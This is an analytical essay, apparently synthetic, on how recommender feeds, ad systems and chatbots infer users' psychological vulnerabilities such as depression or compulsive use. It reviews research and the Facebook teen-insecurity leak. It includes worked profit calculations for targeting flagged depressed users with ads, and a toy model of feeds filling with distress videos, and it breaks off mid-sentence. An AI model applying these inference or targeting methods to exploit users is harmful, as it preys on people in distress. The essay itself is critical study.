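# How personalization systems infer psychological vulnerabilities, and the harms that can follow

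## Psychological vulnerability, personalization and the argument for concern

Personalization systems choose or write content for a user based on data about that user. They include recommender feeds on social media and video platforms, targeted advertising, and chatbots. Most of the data are records of behaviour, such as what someone watched and for how long, what they typed, and when they came back. These records reflect a person's mental condition as well as their tastes. Researchers in psychology, computer science and law have therefore asked whether systems that adapt to behaviour also adapt to fears, compulsions and low moods, and how that affects the people who have them.

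A man who has felt low for some weeks might open a video app late in the evening, flick past the comedy clips and stay with the sad ones, such as a break-up, a funeral or someone telling the camera that they feel worthless. Even if he presses no buttons, the app records the extra seconds he spends watching, and the next evening more sad clips appear near the top of his feed. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes a nearly identical case. A depressed user engages more with content about sadness and hopelessness, so a platform that optimizes for engagement supplies more of it, which might aggravate the depression while it raises engagement. The paper notes that the same procedure is harmless when the content is taco recipes.

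Users report both harm and benefit. *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a woman with obsessive compulsive disorder who stopped using TikTok for a time because videos about her symptoms were making them worse. Pressing "not interested" did not seem to help. Another woman credits TikTok's videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with leading her to a diagnosis and to treatment that changed her life, but she now cannot get the videos off her feed. Neither woman can inspect TikTok's software, so their accounts are weak evidence of how it works.

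### What makes a person vulnerable

Strümke and colleagues call a person vulnerable if "permanent or momentary psychological characteristics" make it particularly difficult for them to choose autonomously and to act with full awareness of the consequences. They add that vulnerable people may get worse, for instance going from mild to major depression, without noticing it or being able to prevent it.

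Psychologists call lasting characteristics traits and momentary ones states. An anxiety disorder is a trait in this sense, and anxiety on a particular evening is a state. Someone with the disorder may have a calm evening, and someone without it may panic about an exam. In a personalization system's records, a trait shows up across months, while a state may show up only in the last twenty minutes. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) covers recommenders that adjust to a user's current mood or long-term dispositions.

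Vulnerability also depends on context, so a characteristic that is a weakness in one setting may not be one in another. Strümke and colleagues pair each characteristic in their list of examples with a setting in which it becomes a weakness: low impulse control with in-game purchases, excessive worry with a feed full of bad news, and the risk-taking that can accompany bipolar disorder with online gambling.

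Policy makers have mostly defined vulnerability by group instead. *Vulnerable by Design*, by Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, reviews European, British and American policy on AI and online platforms and finds that it ties vulnerability mainly to characteristics such as age, disability and ethnic origin. It also finds that these policies do not explicitly count people with eating disorders as vulnerable, even though dieting videos may be dangerous to them while doing most viewers no harm.

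Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, arguing that everyone who uses a digital marketplace is subject to what they call digital vulnerability. Users are exposed to a seller that observes them, runs experiments on them and redesigns the environment in which they choose. This exposure grows the longer the relationship lasts, because the seller keeps learning. On this view, most people become vulnerable because of the marketplace's design rather than arriving that way.

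### A mourner, a gambler and an insomniac

Three people show where these definitions come apart.

A 40-year-old woman whose husband died in the spring belongs to no protected group, so a definition of vulnerability based on group membership excludes her. Under Strümke and colleagues' definition, whether she is vulnerable depends on how grief affects her choices. She qualifies if she buys an overpriced memorial package that she would have refused if she weren't grieving. But suppose she deliberately looks for videos about widowhood because nothing else on the app seems true to her. That choice looks as autonomous as anyone's, and the videos may still make her worse. A definition based on autonomy alone would miss her, which is a reason to make harm a separate criterion.

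A recovering gambler who has not placed a bet for two years remains susceptible to gambling, but on most days this does not affect his decisions. Helberger and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between dispositional vulnerability, which could show itself, and occurrent vulnerability, which does. The gambler is dispositionally vulnerable all year and becomes occurrently vulnerable when a free-bet offer appears on his screen on payday. It is doubtful whether he belongs to a protected group. European consumer law mentions "mental infirmity", but lawyers disagree about how far its list of grounds extends.

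The third person is a healthy woman who cannot sleep and is scrolling through an endless feed at 3 a.m. She is tired but belongs to no vulnerable group. The idea of digital vulnerability is most useful in a case like hers, because much of her difficulty in stopping comes from the app's design. Strümke and colleagues' definition can cover her too, if exhaustion counts as a momentary psychological characteristic. But then nearly everybody would qualify some night, and the definition starts to turn into the universal one. The phrase "particularly difficult" should prevent this, but it is unclear whether the comparison is with other people at 3 a.m. or with the same woman at noon.

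The usual objection to the universal definition is that a word which applies to everyone does not distinguish anyone. An essay on the legal website Transformative Private Law warns of conceptual inflation, because if everyone is potentially vulnerable, the term gives courts and legislators little help in deciding whom to protect, or how. Helberger and colleagues reply that people can share a disposition yet face very different degrees of risk, and they do not hold that everyone is equally vulnerable or vulnerable all the time. That is fair, but the differences between people still need describing. A betting advert is worse for the gambler than for a man who stakes five pounds a year and enjoys it. Averages can hide such differences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that chatbots were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users, a gap that disappeared in aggregate assessments. The paper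 concedes limits in the realism of its tests, but researchers could not have looked for the gap without first sorting users by vulnerability.

The three cases support an intermediate definition. A psychological vulnerability is a lasting or passing mental characteristic that makes a person easier to harm, or less able to choose freely, in a given context. The mourner qualifies by being easier to harm, the gambler by having a lasting characteristic, and the insomniac by having a passing one. The context includes the app's design, so this definition keeps the central insight of Helberger and colleagues. Its drawback is that regulators cannot use a list to identify who is vulnerable, though a list would be easiest for them to enforce.

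### How feeds and chatbots adapt to a user

A feed cannot weigh up every post on a platform, so its software first gathers a shortlist. For X, the former Twitter, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, put the shortlist at roughly 1,500 posts per request in the version whose code the company released in 2023. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each candidate in various ways. TikTok lists among its predictions the chance that a user will like a video, share it, finish it, skip it, or spend a certain amount of time on it. A formula combines the estimates. X (2026) gives it as

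score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

Here P(action_i) is the predicted probability that the user will take action i, and weight_i sets how much that action counts. Reporting a post or blocking its author has a negative weight. Apart from some adjustments and filters, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Li and Gao point out that the formula's probabilities are forecasts, whereas its weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5; by August 2026 the company had cut the reply weight to 5. Published weights are not always the ones in use. The X code examined in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) loads its weights while the system runs, and they can differ between experimental groups of users.

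As a hypothetical example, suppose a platform gives a finished video a weight of 3, a share 2 and a like 1. For the man with the sad videos, the model predicts that he will finish a funeral clip with probability 0.8, share it with probability 0.01 and like it with probability 0.05. The clip's score is 2.4 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 2.47. For a comedy clip, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.2, so the score is 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.5. He is four times as likely to like the comedy clip, but the funeral clip scores much higher because the score is a sum, in which one strong prediction can make up for several weak ones. The score has no term for his mood or how he will feel tomorrow. *First, do no harm* (2026), a paper on recommendation and suicide prevention, argues that models that prioritize the probability of a click in effect treat all high-engagement content as suitable.

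An engagement objective is a training or ranking goal that rewards watch time, clicks, return visits or similar behaviour. Few platforms rank by engagement alone. Meta, for example, asks Facebook users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. In targeted advertising, the platform similarly estimates how likely each user is to click or buy, and combines the estimate with what the advertiser will pay.

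A chatbot writes its content instead of selecting it. Its developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, then train it on feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well on those predictions. Users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can also serve as feedback. The goal is approval, which differs from engagement because a short, correct answer may please a user and end the conversation. Both goals reward a reaction at or near the moment of use, and neither takes into account the user's condition a month later.

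Training of this sort changes the chatbot for everyone, whereas memory adapts it to one person, usually without changing the model itself. The software saves notes on earlier conversations, or searches the old transcripts, and adds this material to the text the model processes before replying. If the woman who lost her husband mentioned his death in April, that fact may be part of the input in September, when she asks for help booking a holiday.

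### Inferring, representing, targeting and exploiting

Writers on this subject often conflate four different things. Strümke and colleagues do so when they ask whether advertising models are "modelling and thus exploiting" information about vulnerability, since the step from modelling to exploiting needs an argument.

Inferring a vulnerability means drawing a conclusion about a person from data, such as that a user is probably depressed. A researcher can do this with a questionnaire and a set of old posts, and the inference may have no effect on the user.

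Whether a model represents a vulnerability depends on what happens inside it. A ranking model turns a user's history into long strings of numbers, and some pattern in those numbers may differ reliably between depressed users and others, even if no engineer ever labelled anyone as depressed. This is called a latent representation. A system like X's could plausibly contain one, because the company has removed all hand-engineered features and its model learns relevance from each user's record of engagement. Such a pattern can also exist in a model while having little effect on its output.

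Targeting begins when a system treats the user differently because of the vulnerability, whether someone planned this or optimization produced it as a by-product. Targeting can be benign, as when it is meant to protect the user. Strümke and colleagues mention that Facebook has had suicide-prevention tools for more than a decade, and *First, do no harm* proposes ranking risky items lower and therapeutic ones higher for users at high risk.

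Exploiting a vulnerability means taking advantage of it, typically in a way that benefits someone else and harms the person. A clear example is a free-bet offer sent to a recovering gambler because he is likely to give in. Exploitation does not require knowledge of the individual, since a casino that sends the same offer to a million addresses will profit from the gamblers among them without identifying any of them.

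The case of the man with the sad videos is harder to classify. A second viewer, in good spirits, might love melancholy films and leave exactly the same record of pauses and skips. The feed would serve both men the same clips, so it is unclear whether the system has targeted the first man's depression or only followed a taste that both of them display. Any harm would come from a difference between the men that their records do not show.

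### The argument in four premises

The case for concern about such systems runs as follows.

1. Behavioural data carry information about psychological vulnerabilities.
2. Systems that optimize engagement or approval use this information, even when nobody asked them to.
3. The resulting exposure makes some people worse.
4. This is wrongful, and it can be detected and limited at an acceptable cost.

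A signal too faint to be useful to a doctor may still be useful to a program that ranks videos for millions of people. The claim about data therefore does not require that anyone could diagnose a particular user from a viewing history.

The claim that a system uses the information is causal. It means that the feed or the reply would have been different without that information. The claim does not depend on anyone's intentions, and a latent representation alone would not be enough to establish it.

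The claim about harm has to mean that exposure leaves some people worse off than they would have been without it. Comparing a person's condition with how it was a month earlier cannot establish this, because someone whose depression is already deepening may look for sad videos for that reason. Since the claim concerns only some people, an average effect of zero would not rule it out. Serious harm to a few users could be offset by modest benefits to many.

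The last premise combines a moral judgement, a technical claim and a claim about the side effects of remedies, and any one of these can be false even if the others are true. A practice might be wrong but impossible to detect from outside. Or auditors might detect it easily, but the only workable remedy might also remove the videos that led a woman with undiagnosed ADHD to see her doctor. The moral judgement depends less on the claim about harm than the order of the list suggests, since some philosophers hold that using people's weaknesses to steer them wrongs them even if they are not harmed.

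## What behavioural data reveal about a person's mental state

Researchers found signs of mental illness in language long before social media existed. Strümke and colleagues cite work from 1982 that distinguished patients with depression from patients with paranoia using only their speech. Social media later supplied language from millions of people, already typed and dated, and phones and chatbots have since added much more data. Many studies support the premise that such data carry information about vulnerabilities, but it is easy to overstate, because a model can do better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

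### From likes to medical records

The study that made the subject famous, *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), compared the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers with their profiles and test results. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85%. Statisticians call this measure the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that gets every pair right scores 1.

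In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) recruited 476 Twitter users online and gave them a standard depression questionnaire. A model trained on their past tweets classified about 70% of the users correctly. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) set a harder test in *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records*, using only posts written before a patient's first diagnosis. Their 683 participants were emergency-department patients who shared their Facebook posts and medical records, and 114 had a diagnosis of depression on file. The model reached an AUROC of 0.69, which means that, given one patient with a diagnosis and one without, it would give the undiagnosed patient the higher score almost a third of the time.

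### Which symptom leaves which trace

Depression tends to turn attention inward, and people with depressive symptoms use "I", "me" and "my" more than others do. All-or-nothing thinking shows up in absolutist words such as "always", "never" and "completely". Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) describe two further signs that do not depend on wording in their review of 36 studies, *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*. Depressed users tend to post less and interact less with others, which fits social withdrawal, and people who sleep badly may post late at night or very early in the morning. Withdrawal also makes depression harder to detect, because the people who withdraw most leave the least text to analyse.

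Viewing histories can show signs of compulsive use even when a person types nothing. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about compulsive use, asking about, for example, relapse, withdrawal and conflict with other parts of life. They then invited the same people to request their viewing histories from TikTok and share them, a method known as data donation. The 107 usable donations contained 4.2 million video views. Users whom the survey classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the least affected group. Their sessions were no longer than other people's, at eight or nine minutes, but they returned after four or five hours instead of nine and did more of their viewing at night.

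The groups did not differ reliably in how often they finished a video, how often they pressed like, or how cheerful the videos were. Compulsion showed in the timing of use and hardly at all in the content, although Yang and colleagues judged cheerfulness crudely, from the videos' written descriptions. A model using a few such features found 46% of the users who were highly likely to be addicted, and 67% of the people it flagged belonged to that group. TikTok logs more detail than a donated history contains, so the company could presumably do better.

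Search queries can be the most explicit trace because people type in their symptoms. A man with health anxiety may look up the same mole every night for a week. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) compared the Google searches, YouTube histories and ChatGPT logs of 212 people in India. Searches were best for inferring religion and income, while chats were particularly revealing of age, education and voting preference. The comparison did not include mental-health conditions, but it suggests that a company holding several kinds of record learns more than a company holding only one.

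Most of the evidence on purchases that Strümke and colleagues cite comes from clinical studies. One psychiatric study found that compulsive buying was frequent among bipolar patients in a manic phase. In another, 29% of depressed patients also had an impulse control disorder, and in a third, people reported more relief from stress the more they spent. A sudden run of large orders at 4 a.m. might therefore be a symptom, but the buyer might also be preparing for a wedding. Inferring illness from purchases is harder than studying how known patients shop, as the psychiatrists did, because most large orders have an innocent explanation.

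Phones add data on movement, sleep and the daily pattern of app use. Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, followed 28 adults for two weeks and found that those with more severe symptoms moved about on a less regular daily schedule and used their phones more. Strümke and colleagues say that phone data give predictions about as accurate as those from social media, with much smaller samples. The small samples may partly explain that accuracy. In *Depression Predictions from GPS-Based Mobility Do Not Generalize Well to Large Demographically Heterogeneous Samples*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied one procedure to two groups and obtained an AUROC of 0.82 among 57 students but 0.57 among 5,262 people from across the United States. Students at one college share a campus and a timetable, so a week spent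 in bed stands out more than it would among night nurses, lorry drivers and pensioners, who have no common routine. Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Rhythmicity in App Usage to Predict Depressive Symptoms*, the protocol for a countrywide study of students' app use, also say that earlier studies were few, small and low in accuracy.

### Conversations with a chatbot

A chat history combines several of these traces. It contains long passages in the user's own words, the time of each message, and often an explicit account of what is wrong. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each had completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question measure of depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least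 moderate symptoms. The 195 people who scored in that range used ChatGPT differently from the other 571.

| Average per person | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations showing loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations showing sustained self-blame or hopelessness | 0.7% | 2.0% |
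| "I", "me" and similar words per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Absolutist words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Several of the differences between the groups are proportionally large, but even in the group with more symptoms, about 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health. Many individuals in the two groups look alike. The best model that Sehgal and colleagues trained on language reached an AUROC of only 0.591. It identified 49% of the people with moderate or worse symptoms, and 34% of those it flagged had such symptoms, compared with about 25% of all participants. The researchers conclude that this performance is too weak for screening.

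The study's result probably understates what a company could infer. The model applied a simple statistical formula to counts of words in psychological categories, and it did not use the time of day. A strong language model reading whole conversations would have much more information, including plain statements such as "I haven't got out of bed since Sunday". Even ChatGPT's replies alone contained some signal, because they follow the subject and tone of the conversation.

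Inferring personality works somewhat better than inferring depression. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Low emotional stability, a tendency towards worry and low mood, comes closest to a vulnerability. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a model on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to place each person in one of three levels for each trait. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline. This gain is relative, so from a baseline of one in three, the model would be right about 48% of the time. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a Euronews report on the study (Desmarais, 2026),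 gives the highest accuracy as 61%. The model did particularly well on agreeableness and emotional stability and poorly on conscientiousness, and its accuracy improved with longer chat histories.

A chatbot has an advantage over a feed here because it can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw people out produced trait estimates that correlated at 0.44 with users' questionnaire scores, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. Results can be weaker when models only read what somebody has already said. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models the transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and stressed the models' limits.

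Often no inference is necessary, because users volunteer the information. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% contained personal health information, under a broad definition that included exercise routines and ages given for context. Stigmatized conditions (mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use) made up 8% of the health disclosures, or under 2% of all conversations.

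Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved to memory before OpenAI redesigned the memory feature in 2026. In 95% of cases, the user's preceding message contained no request to remember anything. They argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, as when a question about a cough became a note about a "persistent" one. By their own counts, however, memory seems to drop most symptoms. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory, and the share for stigmatized conditions fell from 8% to 5%. The symptoms that memory keeps may still matter a good deal, since notes about them can resurface long after the symptoms have gone.

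### Private attributes inside a recommender

A recommender learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user. People with similar habits get similar embeddings, so if men and women tend to choose different films, their embeddings will tend to differ too.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured how accurately an outsider could infer users' gender and age from their embeddings. They trained recommenders on film ratings, music listening and short-video viewing. They then trained a second model to predict gender or age group from the embeddings of 80% of the users, and tested it on the other 20%. For 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens, the second model predicted gender correctly 70 to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and chose the right one of three age groups 57 to 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A private attribute can be inferred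 this way only to the extent that it correlates with differences in taste. The second model could predict age on one music dataset but not on another.

*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) looks for such patterns without using gender labels. It breaks a shopping recommender's internal representation down into 50 components and uses a language model to describe the products that activate each one most. Six components responded to women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. The paper calls this a gender-sensitive axis, which slightly overstates the finding, because the components identify types of product, and a man buying dresses for his wife could activate them too. Similarly, a component that responds to videos about hopelessness would not necessarily show that the viewer feels hopeless.

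Outsiders may be able to infer personal attributes without access to the model. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, infer attributes such as gender, age and occupation from a list of recommended items, which somebody could copy from a screenshot. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, find that outsiders can often identify a film or book by comparing its numerical representation with public descriptions. Companies sometimes share these representations on the assumption that nobody can read them. Knowing a few of a person's ratings can then help an outsider find that person's record and everything else in it.

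None of these experiments tested a mental-health attribute, but they make it likely that recommenders also hold some information about depression or compulsion, since those conditions affect what people watch and when. Concept probes, which test whether a characteristic can be read from a model's internals, could measure how much. The figures for gender probably overstate what such probes would find. Everyone on MovieLens has a gender, and it shapes film choices for years, whereas a depressive episode affects a minority of users and may last a few months.

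### Proxy labels and real patients

Training a depression detector requires data from thousands of people whose condition is known. Clinical interviews are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a proxy. They compare randomly chosen users with users who have posted "I was diagnosed with depression", used a certain hashtag or joined a support forum. But people who announce a diagnosis in public tend to talk about it, so a model can separate the two groups by learning to recognize talk about depression. It will then miss people with depression who don't post about it.

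In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether models built on proxies for a schizophrenia diagnosis work on actual patients. Models built on three common kinds of proxy did well on new data of the same kind but poorly on patients. Strümke and colleagues note that the paper warns against relying on such signals for clinical decisions.

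Phiri and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature on depression. In the 20 studies that relied on people's own statements or did not explain how they established depression, the average correlation between a model's predictions and depression was 0.72. In the 16 that used a recognized questionnaire or diagnostic framework, it was 0.47. By the usual conversion, assuming groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.77. The average correlation was 0.67 for public platforms such as Twitter and 0.37 for private ones such as Facebook, although only five studies fell into the private category. Even the lower figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because Phiri and colleagues took the best model from any study that compared several. Expressed as a correlation, the ChatGPT result of Sehgal and colleagues is about 0.16.

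This objection defeats any claim that software can diagnose people from their posts, but it does less to weaken the argument about personalization. A proxy model finds people who talk openly about being depressed, and that might be enough for targeting ads or ranking a feed. A ranking model learns from behaviour alone, so it has no mismatch between a proxy and a clinical label, but for the same reason its success doesn't show who is ill.

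### Why moods are harder to infer than dispositions

Strümke and colleagues report that passing emotional states have proved harder to infer than stable traits. Part of the reason is that a passing state leaves less data. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, people with more symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations late at night, compared with 9.7% for the others. Over 20 conversations, the expected difference is less than one late-night conversation, which chance could easily hide. Over 2,000 conversations, it is 90. Chance variation between evenings tends to cancel out over a long record, but a system can infer a low mood that lasts one day only from that day's data.

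Some errors persist however much data a system collects. A nurse on permanent night shifts will look like an insomniac however many months the record covers. Comparing her behaviour with her own past can help, because a change from her usual pattern is more informative than a difference from other people's. But a change also has many possible causes, such as a new baby, a new job or binge-watching a television series.

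Inferences about mood are also difficult to check. Researchers must ask people how they feel at the time, which usually means interrupting them several times a day. Most studies instead compare a single questionnaire with a record covering a much longer period. The PHQ-8 asks about two weeks, while a donated ChatGPT history may go back years, so someone who was badly depressed last winter and has recovered counts as healthy even though the winter's conversations are still in the data. Kosinski and colleagues suggested a similar mismatch to explain why their model's predictions of life satisfaction correlated at only 0.17 with people's answers. They thought the answers changed with passing moods, while the likes had built up over a long time.

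Personalization systems usually have to infer a person's mental state from statistical patterns in their behaviour, but chatbot users sometimes state it directly, for example by typing "I'm having a panic attack". Companies are also interested in cases where the signs are subtler. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 described identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure".

### A thousand users

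Suppose that 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are depressed, and that a moderately accurate classifier has a sensitivity of 70% (it flags 70% of depressed users) and a specificity of 70% (it correctly leaves 70% of the others unflagged). It would flag 70 users who are depressed and 270 who are not.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 630 | 660 |
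| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged user is depressed is

P(depressed | flagged) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 20.6%

Healthy users outnumber depressed ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among healthy users makes almost four out of five flags wrong. A doctor who diagnosed depression on this basis would be negligent, but an advertiser may still find the flags worth paying for, because flagged users are twice as likely to be depressed as users of the platform overall.

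A classifier that flags depressed users is commercially useful only if they respond differently from other users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, and the classifier flags 340 people, including 70 of those 100. An advert for comfort shopping costs 13p per person to show and earns £10 per sale, and 3% of depressed users and 1% of the others buy something. Showing it to all 1,000 users brings in an average of 12 sales, or £120, for £130, a loss of £10. Showing it only to the flagged users brings in an average of 4.8 sales, or £48, for £44.20. That is a profit of £3.80, or £3,800 per million users.

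The classifier that Sehgal and colleagues trained is weaker than this imaginary one. Its published figures imply a sensitivity of about 49% and a specificity of about 68%. Among the same 1,000 users, it would flag roughly 49 people correctly and 289 wrongly, so 14% of those flagged would be depressed. The comfort-shopping campaign would then nearly break even, losing about 40p. A weak classifier can still be profitable if the difference in response is larger or the advert cheaper, but performing better than chance does not guarantee a profit.

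If the platform sells access to flagged users, the 270 people whom the hypothetical classifier wrongly flags will receive adverts designed for somebody in distress. If the platform uses the flags to protect users, those people will get helpline messages they do not need, and Sehgal and colleagues warn that people may learn to dismiss prompts that appear too often. A wrong flag in a ranking model may fade as the user's behaviour contradicts it, but a wrong note in a chatbot's memory can stay until the user finds and deletes it. A protective system with these error rates would also miss 30 of the 100 people it was built to help.

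Mistakes are also unevenly distributed across groups. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users had stated their age, gender or similar details, then had a language model infer these from the rest of the chats. The model did well on average, but it misclassified half the women as men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A depression model could easily have similar biases. If it learned mostly from young, English-speaking users who write about their feelings, it might overlook an older man with depression who complains only of tiredness and back pain, and flag a poet who is not depressed.

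### How far the first premise holds

Behavioural data carry information about psychological vulnerabilities. The evidence for depression comes from questionnaires and medical records as well as proxies such as hashtags, and the evidence for compulsive use comes from donated viewing logs. Predictions are usually only modestly accurate. The AUROC tends to fall between about 0.6 and 0.8 when researchers check predictions against a more reliable measure than a hashtag, and it can drop close to chance when a method developed on students is applied to the general population. Lasting characteristics are easier to infer than temporary ones, unless users state how they feel.

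Heavy users with long records are the most exposed, above all those who write about their troubles. A model has little data on someone who has withdrawn from social media, and it may miss someone whose illness takes an unusual form. Platforms hold more data than any academic team and can combine several kinds, so the published accuracies are better read as a rough minimum for what a company could achieve if it tried. The premise that behavioural data reveal mental state is strong enough to support the rest of the argument, provided it is limited to groups. A platform may be able to determine that one group of viewers contains twice as many depressed people as another without being able to identify which viewers are depressed.

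## How recommendation feeds and advertising respond to a vulnerability

A company targets a vulnerability deliberately when someone there decides to sell or show things to people in a certain state of mind. Targeting is incidental when software that maximizes clicks or watch time treats vulnerable users differently without anyone planning it. Evidence of deliberate targeting comes mostly from documents and testimony about what people at the company intended. Incidental targeting involves no intent to document, so researchers look for it by comparing what a system shows to different users.

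### The Facebook document and the company's denial

On 1 May 2017, The Australian published a story about the leaked Facebook document on teenagers who felt "worthless" or "insecure". According to Strümke and colleagues, the document covered users as young as 14, and its list of moods also included "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" and "a failure". It outlined how Facebook could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and it showed that Facebook was interested in helping advertisers reach young users who were thinking about looking good or losing weight.

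Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that the story's premise was misleading and that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional ...". It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous and aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target adverts. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

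This denial is narrow. A company that doesn't let advertisers target "insecure teenagers" can still tell them when teenagers feel most insecure. If aggregated data showed that teenagers feel worst about their bodies on Sunday evenings, a gym could buy adverts for that time without learning anything about any individual. A former executive of the company also disputed the denial in The Guardian's *I'm an ex-Facebook exec* (2017), writing that he believed Facebook was lying if it wanted people to think that such targeting was not even possible. His claim is about what the platform could do and doesn't establish whether it did it.

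Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee and whistleblower, went further in testimony to the US Senate in April 2025. She said the company let advertisers know when teenagers were depressed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*. If a girl deleted a selfie, for example, an advertiser might see a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the allegations "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement.

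A week later, Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta's chief executive and quoted internal messages that cast doubt on the 2017 statement. While staff were discussing how to respond to The Australian, Joel Kaplan, then vice-president for global public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it did not target people based on insecurity or how they were feeling. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." In another exchange, an employee worried about a "slippery slope" after seeing a research topic about young mothers and their emotional state. *Social Media Addiction Bellwether in Jury's Hands*, a March 2026 newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reports that Grassley and two other senators were still complaining that Meta's answers were incomplete.

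Sherman's reply might mean that Facebook did target insecurity, or that nobody at the company could rule it out because the advertising system used so many signals. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the public denial, but the messages Grassley quotes do not describe any particular campaign. There is good evidence that Facebook analysed teenagers' insecurity with advertisers in mind, but the claim that it then targeted adverts at that insecurity depends much more on Wynn-Williams's account.

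The second reading of Sherman's reply is plausible because advertisers often leave the final choice of audience to software. Suppose a seller of diet supplements asks to reach women aged 18 to 24 and pays the platform for each purchase. The platform's software then predicts who will buy. If women who have just deleted a photo of themselves buy more often, and the data includes those deletions, the software will show them more of the adverts, even if nobody at the seller or the platform has thought about deleted photos.

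### A toy model of watch time

A feed can do the same with watch time. Suppose a platform has only two kinds of video and ranks them by how long people are likely to watch. Everyone watches ordinary videos for 20 seconds. Distress videos, about subjects such as hopelessness or starvation, bore or repel most users, but a vulnerable 5% find them hard to stop watching.

| Seconds watched | Most users (95%) | Vulnerable users (5%) | Average |
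|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Distress video | 8 | 26 | 8.9 |

The average for distress videos is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 26 = 8.9 seconds. If the platform used one ranking for everybody, it would always place ordinary videos above distress videos, and nobody would see a distress video.

A personalized ranking compares the two kinds of video separately for each user. For 95% of users, distress videos hold attention for 8 seconds and other videos for 20, so their feeds don't change. The other 5% watch distress videos for 26 seconds and other videos for 20, so their feeds fill with distress videos. Average watch time across the platform becomes 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 26 = 20.3 seconds. An engineer who tested the new ranking would see a gain of 1.5% and probably approve it. The ranking would have sorted users perfectly by vulnerability, even though neither the code nor the test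 results referred to it.

This assumes that the platform already knows how long each user will watch. Suppose instead that it is unsure, and that p is the probability that a given user belongs to the vulnerable group. The expected watch time for a distress video is then

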